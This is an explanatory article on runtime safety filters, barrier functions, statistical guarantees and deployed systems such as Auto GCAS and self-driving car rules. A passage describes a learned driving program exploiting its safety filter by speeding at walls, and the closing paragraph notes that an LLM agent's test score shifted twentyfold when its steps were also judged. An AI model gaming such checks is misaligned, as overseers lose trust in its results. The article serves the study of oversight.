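Delay is more dangerous, because the car keeps moving while the monitor works. The time between checks, the calculation time and the brakes' response time all add to the stopping distance. The monitor must therefore act earlier, and earlier still if the driver might be accelerating. Longer simulations add to the delay and also magnify errors in the starting state. Engineers can shorten the simulations by computing a larger backup set in advance.

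Gatekeeper is less affected by slow calculations because the vehicle always has a committed trajectory that includes its own backup. If the next check is late, the vehicle continues along a path that has already passed its check. The model still has to include any delay in the brakes.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping is the natural backup for a car, but an aeroplane that stops in the air falls. Stopping a chemical plant can also cause an accident, as it did in the batch reactor.

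The backup set can consist of moving states instead of resting ones, as long as the machine stays within a safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane repeatedly flying a circle in clear air. A spacecraft can also coast around another one on an orbit that never comes too close.

Such a path may be so narrow that a slight disturbance pushes the machine off it. The backup controller must therefore be able to steer back, and engineers must show that a region around the path is safe too. For an aeroplane that circles as its backup, the guarantee also lasts only as long as the fuel, unless the backup includes a safe landing. If fuel is part of the state, the monitor can require enough for both circling and landing. In bad weather or far from an airport, there may be no such backup, and runtime assurance can then protect the aeroplane only for a limited time.

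### Can a learner come to depend on its filter?

Suppose a program learns to drive with a filter that always brakes in time. The program receives a reward for speed and never crashes, so it may learn to drive straight at walls and rely on the filter to brake. The car is safe until the filter fails or somebody removes it.

How the program records its experience can make this worse. If it proposes to accelerate, the filter brakes instead, and the program records "accelerated, no crash", it will wrongly learn that accelerating was safe. Recording the action the filter took avoids this error, but the program may still not learn to brake on its own, because the filter brakes for it.

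Designers can subtract some reward whenever the filter intervenes. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* mentions earlier work that uses such penalties, but its own method does not use them. A penalty that is too small won't change the program's behaviour, and one that is too large may teach it to stay far from any boundary or not to move at all. According to Hobbs and colleagues, researchers are still studying the right way to include runtime assurance in training.

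The simplest answer is to keep the filter on after training, since the safety proof assumes it is there. The controller's dependence on the filter then matters mainly when the filter fails. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as extra protection for a controller that already deserves some confidence. They also suggest comparing designs by how often the backup takes over. Counting these takeovers can reveal dependence, because a program learning to drive safely should need the filter less over time.

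## What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong?

Suppose a filter calculates that a car is 45 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. On a dry road the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter treats the state as safe. But if the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 metres and hits the wall at about 6 metres per second, even if it brakes fully and immediately. If the road is dry but the brakes respond half a second late, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. If the distance sensor reads 45 metres when the true distance is 38, the car can't stop in time even with perfect brakes on a dry road.

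The proofs show that the car stays in its safe set *if* its brakes deliver 5 m/s² immediately and the measured state is the true one, so these crashes don't contradict them. Every guarantee described so far has similar conditions. Engineers can allow for errors by designing for the worst case, calculating the probability of failure, or measuring the errors and setting a margin from the data.

### Designing for the worst case

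If the road may be wet and the brakes may be half a second late, the designer can require $d \geq v^2/8 + v/2$. At 20 metres per second, this comes to 60 metres.

A *robust barrier function* puts the allowance into the condition on the rate of change. Suppose the input that reaches the machine may differ from the commanded one by up to $\delta$, and let $g$ be the amount by which $dh/dt$ changes for each unit of input. The margin may then shrink faster than the model predicts, by up to $|g|\delta$, so the filter requires

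$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h + |g|\,\delta$$

where $dh/dt$ is the rate that the model predicts. For the car, this means commanding $\delta$ more braking than before. That is impossible at the edge of the safe set, where the ordinary filter already demands full braking, so the designer has to shrink the safe set, as in the 60-metre rule.

*Input-to-state safety* is a weaker requirement. Under it, a disturbance may push the system out of its safe set, but only by a limited amount. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions for this purpose. The "input" in the name is the disturbance, so *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the term "disturbance-to-state safety" to avoid confusion with the control input.

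Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h + \frac{|g|^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the designer chooses $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value makes the filter more cautious. The disturbance can still reduce the true rate by up to $|g|\delta$. But $|g|^2/\varepsilon - |g|\delta$ is never less than $-\varepsilon\delta^2/4$, whatever the value of $g$. If the system starts in its safe set, it follows that

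$$h \geq -\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta^2}{4\gamma}$$

at all times. With $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 4$ and a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², the margin can't fall below −1 metre, so the designer could keep the car off the wall by treating the wall as one metre closer. A disturbance twice as large could push the car four times as far. The filter itself doesn't contain $\delta$, so the designer can install it first and work out the guarantee once somebody has measured the disturbance. Like the robust condition, it needs actuators with capacity to spare.

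Alan and colleagues tested this on a heavy truck without a trailer. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle that braked hard, and it received a recording of that vehicle's movements so that those movements were the same in every run. An ordinary barrier-function filter kept the distance in simulation but consistently failed on the road because the truck's acceleration lagged behind the commands. The commanded and actual accelerations differed by as much as 4 m/s², so the team assumed a worst case of 4.5 m/s².

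With a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.8, the formula guarantees only that the truck will come at most 40.5 metres closer than it should, which is useless for vehicles about 25 metres apart. The team therefore made $\varepsilon$ smaller as the margin shrank, so the filter became stricter near the boundary. With one such setting, the guaranteed limit was 4.38 metres, and in three runs the truck always stayed at least 0.35 metres farther away than required.

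The experiment went better than the proof required. The truck should stop 2 metres behind the other vehicle, so a shortfall of 4.38 metres would still allow a collision. The bound of 4.5 m/s² came from measurements of one unloaded truck. A trailer could make the lag worse, and the guarantee would then be wrong until somebody repeated the measurements.

### When the state is only an estimate

A filter works with an estimate of the state, and small errors can add up. Suppose the car's distance reading can be off by 3 metres and its speed reading by 1 metre per second. A car that appears to be 45 metres away at 20 metres per second may really be 42 metres away at 21 metres per second, where it would need 44.1 metres to stop.

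Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build this allowance into the filter. If $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state and $\bar{e}$ the largest possible error, the input must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}(\hat{x},u) - \bar{e}\,\big(L_1 + L_2\|u\|\big) \geq -\gamma h(\hat{x})$$

The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how much the terms of the barrier condition can change when the state changes slightly. The size of the input $u$ appears because an error in the state estimate also causes an error in the predicted effect of the input. A larger input makes this second error larger, so a strong correction based on a bad estimate can make things worse.

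They tested the filter on a simulated Segway watched by a fixed camera. A program trained on 800 images estimated the machine's position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, and the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. But the robust filter assumed errors of at most 0.2, and the largest error in its run was 0.201, so the proof did not strictly cover the run. They also estimated the constants by comparing neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper change between them.

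The proof needs a limit on the error at every state, whereas machine-learning researchers, as Dean and colleagues point out, usually study the average error. A camera system that is accurate to 10 centimetres on average may be wrong by 10 metres when the sun is low. To get a limit at each state, they assume that the error obeys

$$\|e(x)\| \leq Lr + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_r(x)}}$$

where $n_r(x)$ is the number of training images taken from states within a distance $r$ of $x$, and $L$ and $\sigma$ depend on the learning method and the noise. Four times as many nearby images halve the second term. The formula indicates where to collect data, since the filter tolerates larger errors at some states than at others. It holds only for certain learning methods, though, and not for neural networks in general.

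A more serious limitation is the assumption that each image corresponds to exactly one state. An image of a parked van can look the same whether or not a pedestrian is hidden behind it, and the system can't tell from that image which state is the true one, however many images it was trained on.

Learned perception is the weakest part of these systems because its errors have no natural limit. Brakes may deliver less force than expected, but physics limits how much less. If a camera system misses a stationary lorry, the filter calculates correctly for an empty road and wrongly concludes that the road ahead is safe. A backup controller that uses the same camera system will miss the lorry too, however simple and well verified the controller is.

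Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want conventionally engineered components to guard the learned ones, but they concede that a self-driving car's guards can hardly perceive other vehicles without machine learning. They suggest placing less trust in any one perception system by using several different ones, adding further layers of defence, and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined domains. If two sensors each independently miss one obstacle in a thousand, both miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But heavy spray could blind both at once, and the true figure might then be much closer to one in a thousand.

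### Small risks over many steps

Some disturbances have no known maximum. Engineers often model wind gusts with a bell curve, which gives even enormous gusts a small but nonzero probability, so no finite safety margin covers every gust. They can instead aim for a low probability of failure.

The probability has to refer to the whole path. A risk of 0.1% per step may sound small, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

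$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

A filter that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.001%.

Real risks often aren't independent. If every failure happened on the same few icy mornings, the risk for a whole trip could be as low as 0.1%. When nobody knows how the failures are related, the cautious choice is to add up the risks of all the steps. Here the total is 100%, which provides no safety guarantee.

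A *stochastic barrier function* gives a limit for the whole path directly. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function $B$ that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Its expected value may rise by at most $c$ at each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \leq B(x_k) + c$$

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is then at most

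$$B(x_0) + cN$$

To see why, suppose the system freezes as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of $B$ still rises by at most $c$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $B(x_0) + cN$. $B$ is at least 1 in every frozen run and never negative, so the proportion of frozen runs can't exceed this expected value.

If $B$ is 0.001 at the start, $c$ is 0.000001 and the system runs for 10,000 steps, the limit is

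$$0.001 + 0.000001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.011$$

or 1.1%. At ten steps a second, this covers about 17 minutes. After 28 hours the limit reaches 100%, even if the system is in fact still very safe.

*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) notes that the guarantee lasts forever if $c$ is zero. Jagtap and colleagues explain that this is hard to achieve because it requires a system that tends to return to a resting point and noise that vanishes there, whereas wind keeps blowing at a hovering drone. They therefore accept a positive $c$ and a guarantee that lasts a limited time. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) reports that most certificates for systems with random disturbances still use this idea.

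Jagtap and colleagues also extend the method to some rules about the order of events by running an automaton alongside the system, much like the furnace monitor, and combining the limits for its separate transitions. But their proofs require the noise at each step to be independent of earlier noise and to follow a known distribution. Wind that blows steadily from one side for an hour isn't independent from step to step, and an engineer who has only guessed how often strong gusts occur doesn't know the distribution.

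### Margins from measured errors

*Conformal prediction* sets an error margin from recorded errors, without assuming how they are distributed. Suppose engineers have a model that predicts where a drone will be, and they record its error on 999 test flights. They sort the errors and use the 900th smallest as the margin. If the next flight comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin, however bad the model is, though a bad model produces a large margin.

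In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply this to learned controllers whose environment has unknown dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state and run it forward to predict a trajectory. They then draw a region around each predicted state, large enough that the true trajectory should stay within the regions 90% of the time. If no region touches an unsafe state, the starting state passes.

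The 90% must apply to all the steps together. One method divides the 10% allowance among them. With 50 steps, each would get 0.2%, and with 1,000 calibration runs the margin at each step would be the second-largest error in the data. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs would be too few to give any margin. Another method gives each step a weight, then ranks each run by its largest weighted error. In most tests, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

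They calibrated the regions on 1,000 trajectories and checked 2,000 new ones. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the $N$ new starting states passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

$$\left(\hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the 10% allowance, and $\delta$, set at 5%, allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the result is only about 83%, so the theorem can't exclude a failure rate of one run in six. Bloomfield and Rushby give the typical target for critical computer-controlled systems as less than one failure in a billion demands. To be 95% confident of meeting that target through testing alone, a system would have to handle about three billion demands without a failure.

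The guarantees also cover only short periods. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the new method guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five rival methods gave a useful guarantee beyond one second. In longer simulated runs the new controllers rarely broke the rules, which suggests that the guarantees understate how safe the controllers are. However, all seven test settings were simulations.

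The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that coverage is 90% at every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction gives 90% only on average across starting states, so its predictions might be excellent from most of them and poor from a few dangerous ones. Ma and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the state perfectly, and they call this the most important open problem.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses conformal prediction inside the controller. The method first trains a model of the system, then uses separate data to bound the model's error over a fixed period. The controller includes this bound in its barrier condition, so the real system stays safe for that period with high probability. The coverage guarantee is explicitly an average one. With any such method, a new controller takes the system to new states, where the old measurements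 may not apply.

*Scenario methods* check a barrier function's conditions at sampled states, because the conditions should hold at every state but a computer can check only some states. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) trains neural-network barrier functions from expert demonstrations. It requires the conditions to hold with a margin at the sampled states, and uses conformal prediction to estimate the smallest margin that is enough.

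If a finished barrier function passes at 1,000 states drawn at random, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails at no more than 0.3% of states. But a moving system doesn't visit states at random. A driver who keeps pushing towards the wall spends a long time near the edge of the safe set, and if the states where the function fails are there, the car may enter one on every trip.

### The cost in performance

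All these allowances make a machine slower or more cautious. A car that follows the 60-metre rule keeps 20 metres more distance than it needs on every dry day when its brakes respond promptly.

Alan and colleagues measured this drawback on their truck, which was supposed to follow 25 metres behind the other vehicle at a steady 16 metres per second. In the results below, the margin is the actual distance minus the required one, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the filter becomes stricter near the boundary.

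| $\varepsilon$ at the boundary | $\lambda$ | Extra following distance (m) | Measured lowest margin (m) | Guaranteed lowest margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |

The first setting doubled the following distance. The second and third behaved almost identically on the road, although their guarantees differ by nearly 200 metres. The last has the strongest guarantee of the five, but it let the truck come too close. The guarantee describes the worst that the assumed disturbance could do. It is a poor guide to which setting will work best in practice, so designers also need road tests.

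For stochastic barriers, a designer can usually reduce $c$ by keeping the machine away from states where noise might make it unsafe, but this limits where the machine can go. The learned controllers of Ma and colleagues earned less reward than some other methods in several settings, though those methods had poor safety results. Two other methods matched the long guarantees for simulated drones by training the drone to stay roughly in place.

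Learning during operation can recover some of the lost performance. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for robots such as drones that may carry an unknown load or fly in wind. A neural network learns the disturbance as the robot moves, and conformal prediction estimates how far off the network may be. The filter restricts the robot more while the uncertainty is high and less as data arrive. The guarantee is again a probability, and it depends on the disturbance and the trajectory changing smoothly enough. That condition may not hold if a load suddenly falls off.

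### Hazards that nobody modelled

A larger margin doesn't help against a hazard that is missing from the model. The 60-metre rule allows for a wet road and slow brakes, but not for a collapsed bridge. A stochastic barrier covers only the noise in its equations, and conformal prediction covers only conditions like those in its calibration data. CERN's engineers had planned for a helium leak, but they still underestimated the size of the one in 2008.

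A monitor can detect some wrong assumptions during operation, but only about quantities that its designers thought to measure. For example, it can compare the braking the filter commands with the braking the car achieves, and reduce the speed limit if the difference exceeds the assumed $\delta$.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that whole systems often fail because their boundary was drawn too narrowly, so that the analysis covered the mechanism and its immediate users but not the wider organisation and society. They recommend hazard analysis with methods such as STPA, and mention that Jatho and colleagues used STPA to find unrecognised hazards in a system for monitoring prescription drugs and in a face recognition system for criminal justice. Such an analysis can find more hazards, but it can't prove that none are missing, so Bloomfield and Rushby also want systems that can recover from failures.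 Where a failure would be irreversible, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses and give early warning.

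## What has this achieved in aircraft, cars and robots?

One of the longest-serving systems that override a person or program at the last safe moment is a device that stops fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Pilots sometimes crash a working aircraft because they faint under high acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. The military calls this *controlled flight into terrain*. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to it.

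### The last moment to pull up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unverified controller and the backup is a single manoeuvre. *Auto GCAS*, an account by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, explains that the computer predicts collisions from precise navigation, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance. If a collision is imminent, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

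As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft is upside down in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If it needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses 150 metres before it can pull up. A steady 5 g pull at constant speed then levels it out after about 135 metres more. The computer must therefore take over at least 285 metres above flat ground. The safety margin is the height available minus the height the recovery needs, much like the car's distance to the wall minus its braking distance.

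The computer waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose. If it takes over when there is no danger, which is called a *nuisance activation*, pilots could come to distrust it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries and height margins after 2010 to cover more dangerous situations and reduce nuisance activations. These aims partly conflict because a larger height margin makes the computer intervene more often.

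Pilots can override the system, which also has a drawback. A list of aviation hazards from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes tests of an earlier version that pilots could always override. Overriding the computer for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The testers came to see a full override as a loss of protection, even though pilots had insisted on having the final say.

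### How many aircraft has it saved?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's total is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division gave figures of 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's page is undated, so the totals may differ only because the organisations last updated them at different times. There are more pilots than aircraft because one of the aircraft had two seats.

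Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Asia Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center reviews the data from each incident, which can take up to three months. Some cases are easy to judge. In one, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and his F-16 headed for the ground. The computer rolled the aircraft upright and started to pull up. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder.

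All these figures come from organisations that built, sell or fly the system. The Safety Center's review makes them more credible than a manufacturer's word alone, but a count of saves leaves out the pilots the system failed to save. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. In the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Kevin Price, one of its specialists, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the US Air Force's F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft. To check that, an outsider would need the number of ground collisions per flying hour before and after installation, and ideally the number of nuisance activations.

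According to the U.S. Air Force, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a single failure, in a test programme that ended in 2010. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But test pilots dive on purpose in working aircraft, and real emergencies can be more complicated.

One such emergency happened in South Korea on 6 May 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an F-16 that partly lost electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after take-off. The main horizon display became inaccurate but gave no warning, and its reading differed from the standby display's. The pilot became disoriented, descended to a very low altitude and ejected 710 feet above the ground, suffering minor injuries. The crash destroyed the aircraft.

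A single fault can both make a backup necessary and disable it. Auto GCAS is designed partly to protect disoriented pilots, but when the power dropped, the aircraft reported that the system had failed. That failure also disabled a related function that lets a pilot request a recovery. The head of the investigation named the power loss and the weather as the causes, not the failure of Auto GCAS. Even a working Auto GCAS might not have helped, because the power loss also corrupted the navigation data it needs.

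The system also doesn't protect against collisions between aircraft, which the laboratory blames for about 24% of F-16 losses. The laboratory successfully tested a combined system in 2017, but aircraft would need a fast, encrypted data link to share their positions, and the link used in the tests wasn't suitable for service.

Many aircraft still lack even the ground system. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installation requires new wiring, structural work and a special computer. Reports from Taiwan suggest the work will take until 2028. The US Air Force has had the system on more than 600 F-16s since 2016 and on F-35s since 2019. The US Navy is about to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS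 For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Safe distances between cars

Unlike the ground, other drivers move. If the car in front brakes and the car behind accelerates, a car between them may have no way to avoid a crash. Designers of self-driving cars therefore usually promise only that their car won't *cause* a crash. What that promise means depends on what they assume about other road users.

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

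$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at the greatest possible rate, $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$.

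Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers about 10 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s before it reacts, then covers another 44 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 29 metres. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² too, a gap of 13 metres would be enough.

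The result therefore depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. Cautious numbers produce long gaps, and on a busy road other drivers will keep moving into them. Each time, the car has to make what RSS calls a "proper response", such as braking until the gap is safe again. Less cautious numbers allow normal driving but fail if the car in front stops faster than expected, for instance by hitting something.

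Mobileye says it uses RSS in its own driving systems. This makes RSS the clearest case of public-road use among the three car methods described here, although the claim comes from the method's developer. Even a low crash rate would be hard to attribute to RSS, because it would also reflect the cars' sensors and the rest of their software.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for cars, published a similar idea in March 2019. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) begin with a *safety procedure* for each road user. A car's procedure is to brake at or above a set rate until it stops, while holding a steady course. They also assume a maximum braking rate. Together, these rates determine everywhere the car might be at each moment while it brakes. They call this region of space and time the car's *claimed set*.

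Everyone must start their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap. Suppose two cars approach each other head-on, each travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 m/s². Each needs 40 metres to stop, so both must brake by the time they are 80 metres apart. When one car follows another, only the car behind has to act, because braking by the car in front would make a collision more likely.

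The proof is by contradiction. A car's claimed set doesn't grow once the car has started the safety procedure. If every car starts before any sets overlap, no sets can overlap later, so the cars can't collide.

The word "everyone" is essential, because if one of the two head-on drivers is asleep, the other can start braking at exactly 80 metres and still crash 2.3 seconds later. Nistér and colleagues accept this and promise only that the protected car won't contribute to an unsafe situation. They also leave each road user to allow for their own reaction time, which these figures don't include, so a real car must act earlier.

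The Safety Force Field paper objects to rules such as RSS, which measure the distances ahead and to the side separately and require at least one of them to be adequate. In a traffic jam, a driver who wants to change lanes often has to edge in diagonally before there is a full gap. The car is then too close to the car behind it in both directions, so such a rule forbids the move. The Safety Force Field checks both directions together and can permit it. This objection is about getting through heavy traffic rather than avoiding crashes, and it comes from another company with a product to promote.

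The theory also covers people the car can't see, by assuming that someone may be behind a parked van or around a blind corner. An inattentive pedestrian's "safety procedure" can be to run in any direction as fast as possible, so the car must drive more slowly to leave room for that. NVIDIA's account supports the method with geometry and a claimed mathematical proof, but these don't show that it has prevented crashes on the road.

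### An escape route at every moment

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021), of the Technical University of Munich, proposes that a self-driving car plan for every movement by other road users that is both physically possible and allowed by traffic rules, including sudden emergency braking. If the car planned for everything physically possible, it could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the other car might swerve into it. Planning only for the most likely behaviour would leave it unprepared for anything unusual.

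The car calculates everywhere that each person or vehicle could legally reach, and adds imaginary road users where its view is blocked. It then looks for a path that avoids all these places, the latest moment at which it could still avoid a collision, and an escape manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. In *fail-safe motion planning*, as in gatekeeper, the car follows a new plan only if it includes such an escape. Otherwise, the car carries out the escape it has already verified.

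If somebody breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that they will obey it. This works for a pedestrian who starts to cross illegally some distance ahead. It can't help if an oncoming driver swerves across the line 20 metres away, because there is no room left by the time the software drops the assumption. Under Koschi's definition of legal safety, the self-driving car isn't responsible for that crash.

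The Munich group tested its methods in real research cars, in situations that included jaywalking pedestrians and taxis that braked suddenly. The dissertation's claim that the methods could "drastically reduce the number of traffic accidents" is a forecast by one of their developers.

Koschi himself shows why such tests can't settle the question. A self-driving system would have to cover 7.99 billion kilometres to demonstrate with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. A thousand cars driving day and night at 75 kilometres per hour would take about 12 years, and testing would have to start again after any major change to the software. He concludes that developers need proofs as well as tests. But a proof covers only the planned motion, so the car could still fail to detect a cyclist.

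### Alice in the intersection

A team at Caltech entered a self-driving vehicle called Alice in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Alice had passed extensive testing and completed two of its three tasks at the qualifying event, but it failed the third because of how its parts worked together. That task required left turns into moving traffic. Alice got stuck in the middle of an intersection at the corner of a sharp turn, repeatedly starting and stopping, and nearly caused a collision.

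Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, explain how three sensible design choices led to this:

1. The path planner produced a path with a sharp left turn.
2. To protect the steering system, the controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. Alice therefore couldn't follow the path closely and drifted away from it.
3. The obstacle-avoidance system braked whenever Alice was too far from its path. Braking kept the speed low, so the steering limit still applied, and the cycle began again.

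This fault appeared only under very specific conditions, and the team had not found it in thousands of hours of simulations and more than 300 miles of driving. Two of the three parts were meant to protect the vehicle. Braking is a poor backup in the middle of an intersection, where a car behind or crossing may not stop.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues later analysed a model of the planner, the controller and the vehicle. Alice's controller issued commands at roughly regular intervals, and the planner could change the path between them. The researchers adapted the proof rule for invariants to such systems. The invariant must hold at the start, after every control command, and from then until the next command, even if that command comes as late as the design allows.

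Suppose a car may stray at most 1 metre from its path, drifts sideways at no more than half a metre per second, and receives a command at least every 0.2 seconds. It can drift at most 10 centimetres between commands, so while it is within 90 centimetres of the path, no command can take it out of bounds before the next one. Beyond 90 centimetres, the command must steer it back. The engineer can check this with a version of Nagumo's condition.

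Researchers proved that the vehicle Alice would stay within a fixed distance of its path and keep making progress, provided that the path met certain geometric conditions. They did this by finding a series of invariants that shrank as the vehicle moved along the path. The planner therefore has to produce only paths that the controller can follow, but nobody had given Alice's planner this rule.

This is good evidence that invariants can turn a vague problem ("the parts interact badly") into a precise requirement for one part. It is weaker evidence that verification would have prevented the failure, because the team already knew what had gone wrong when it built the model. A model built before the competition could have left out the steering limit.

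Like Alice's 300 miles, recent robot experiments such as the violation-free racing tests of Clement and colleagues can't show that failures are rare. If a robot completes 30 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. After the three successful runs of the heavy truck that Alan and colleagues tested, the truck's failure rate could be as high as 63%. Such experiments do show that a method can run on real hardware, with its delays and noisy sensors. The people who designed the method usually run the experiments themselves.

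### When every path breaks a rule

All these systems look for a path that obeys every rule, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a car's lane, and the line in the middle of the road is solid. The car can cross the line illegally or wait until the van is moved. If it is programmed never to break a rule, it will stay safely behind the van but make no progress.

In 2019, Andrea Censi, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, proposed *rulebooks* for such cases. Each rule $r$ gives a path $x$ a score $r(x)$, which is zero if the path obeys the rule and higher the more seriously the path breaks it. The designer then ranks the rules. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if

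$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

A path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. A path that obeys every rule beats any path that doesn't, so the ranking matters only when no available path obeys them all.

Suppose the top priority for the car behind the van is keeping clear of other traffic, followed by avoiding delay and then staying behind the solid line.

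| Path | Shortfall in safe distance | Delay | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van is towed | 0 m | 600 s | 0 m |
| Overtake now, despite an oncoming car | 5 m | 0 s | 1 m |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then overtake | 0 m | 10 s | 1 m |

Overtaking right away does worse than both other paths on the most important rule. Of those two, waiting for the oncoming car to pass and then overtaking causes less delay, so it is the best path, even though it breaks the rule about the line.

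Strict ranking can also give silly results. If the tow truck needed only 11 seconds, the car would still cross the line to save one second, because any reduction in delay outranks any distance over the line. Likewise, if reducing risk to people always comes first, a car might drive into a row of parked cars to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk. Designers can avoid this by counting only violations above some threshold, such as delays of more than 30 seconds, but they then have to justify the threshold.

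The ranking doesn't have to be complete. If nobody has decided whether a smooth ride matters more than a short delay, those two rules can stay unranked, which may mean that neither of two paths counts as better than the other. A regulator or manufacturer can rank the rules later without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. People can therefore agree on the most important priorities first and leave the others to each country or company.

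A rulebook can also hide a planning failure. A car that has to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a wall may have been able to avoid both by slowing down two seconds earlier. If engineers judge only the final choice, they may approve the rulebook's ranking and miss that the car had been going too fast.

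## Does the principle carry over to software agents built on language models?

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, receives the result and chooses again. In June 2026, one agent's test score differed more than twentyfold depending on whether its testers judged only the final result or also the steps the agent took to reach it.

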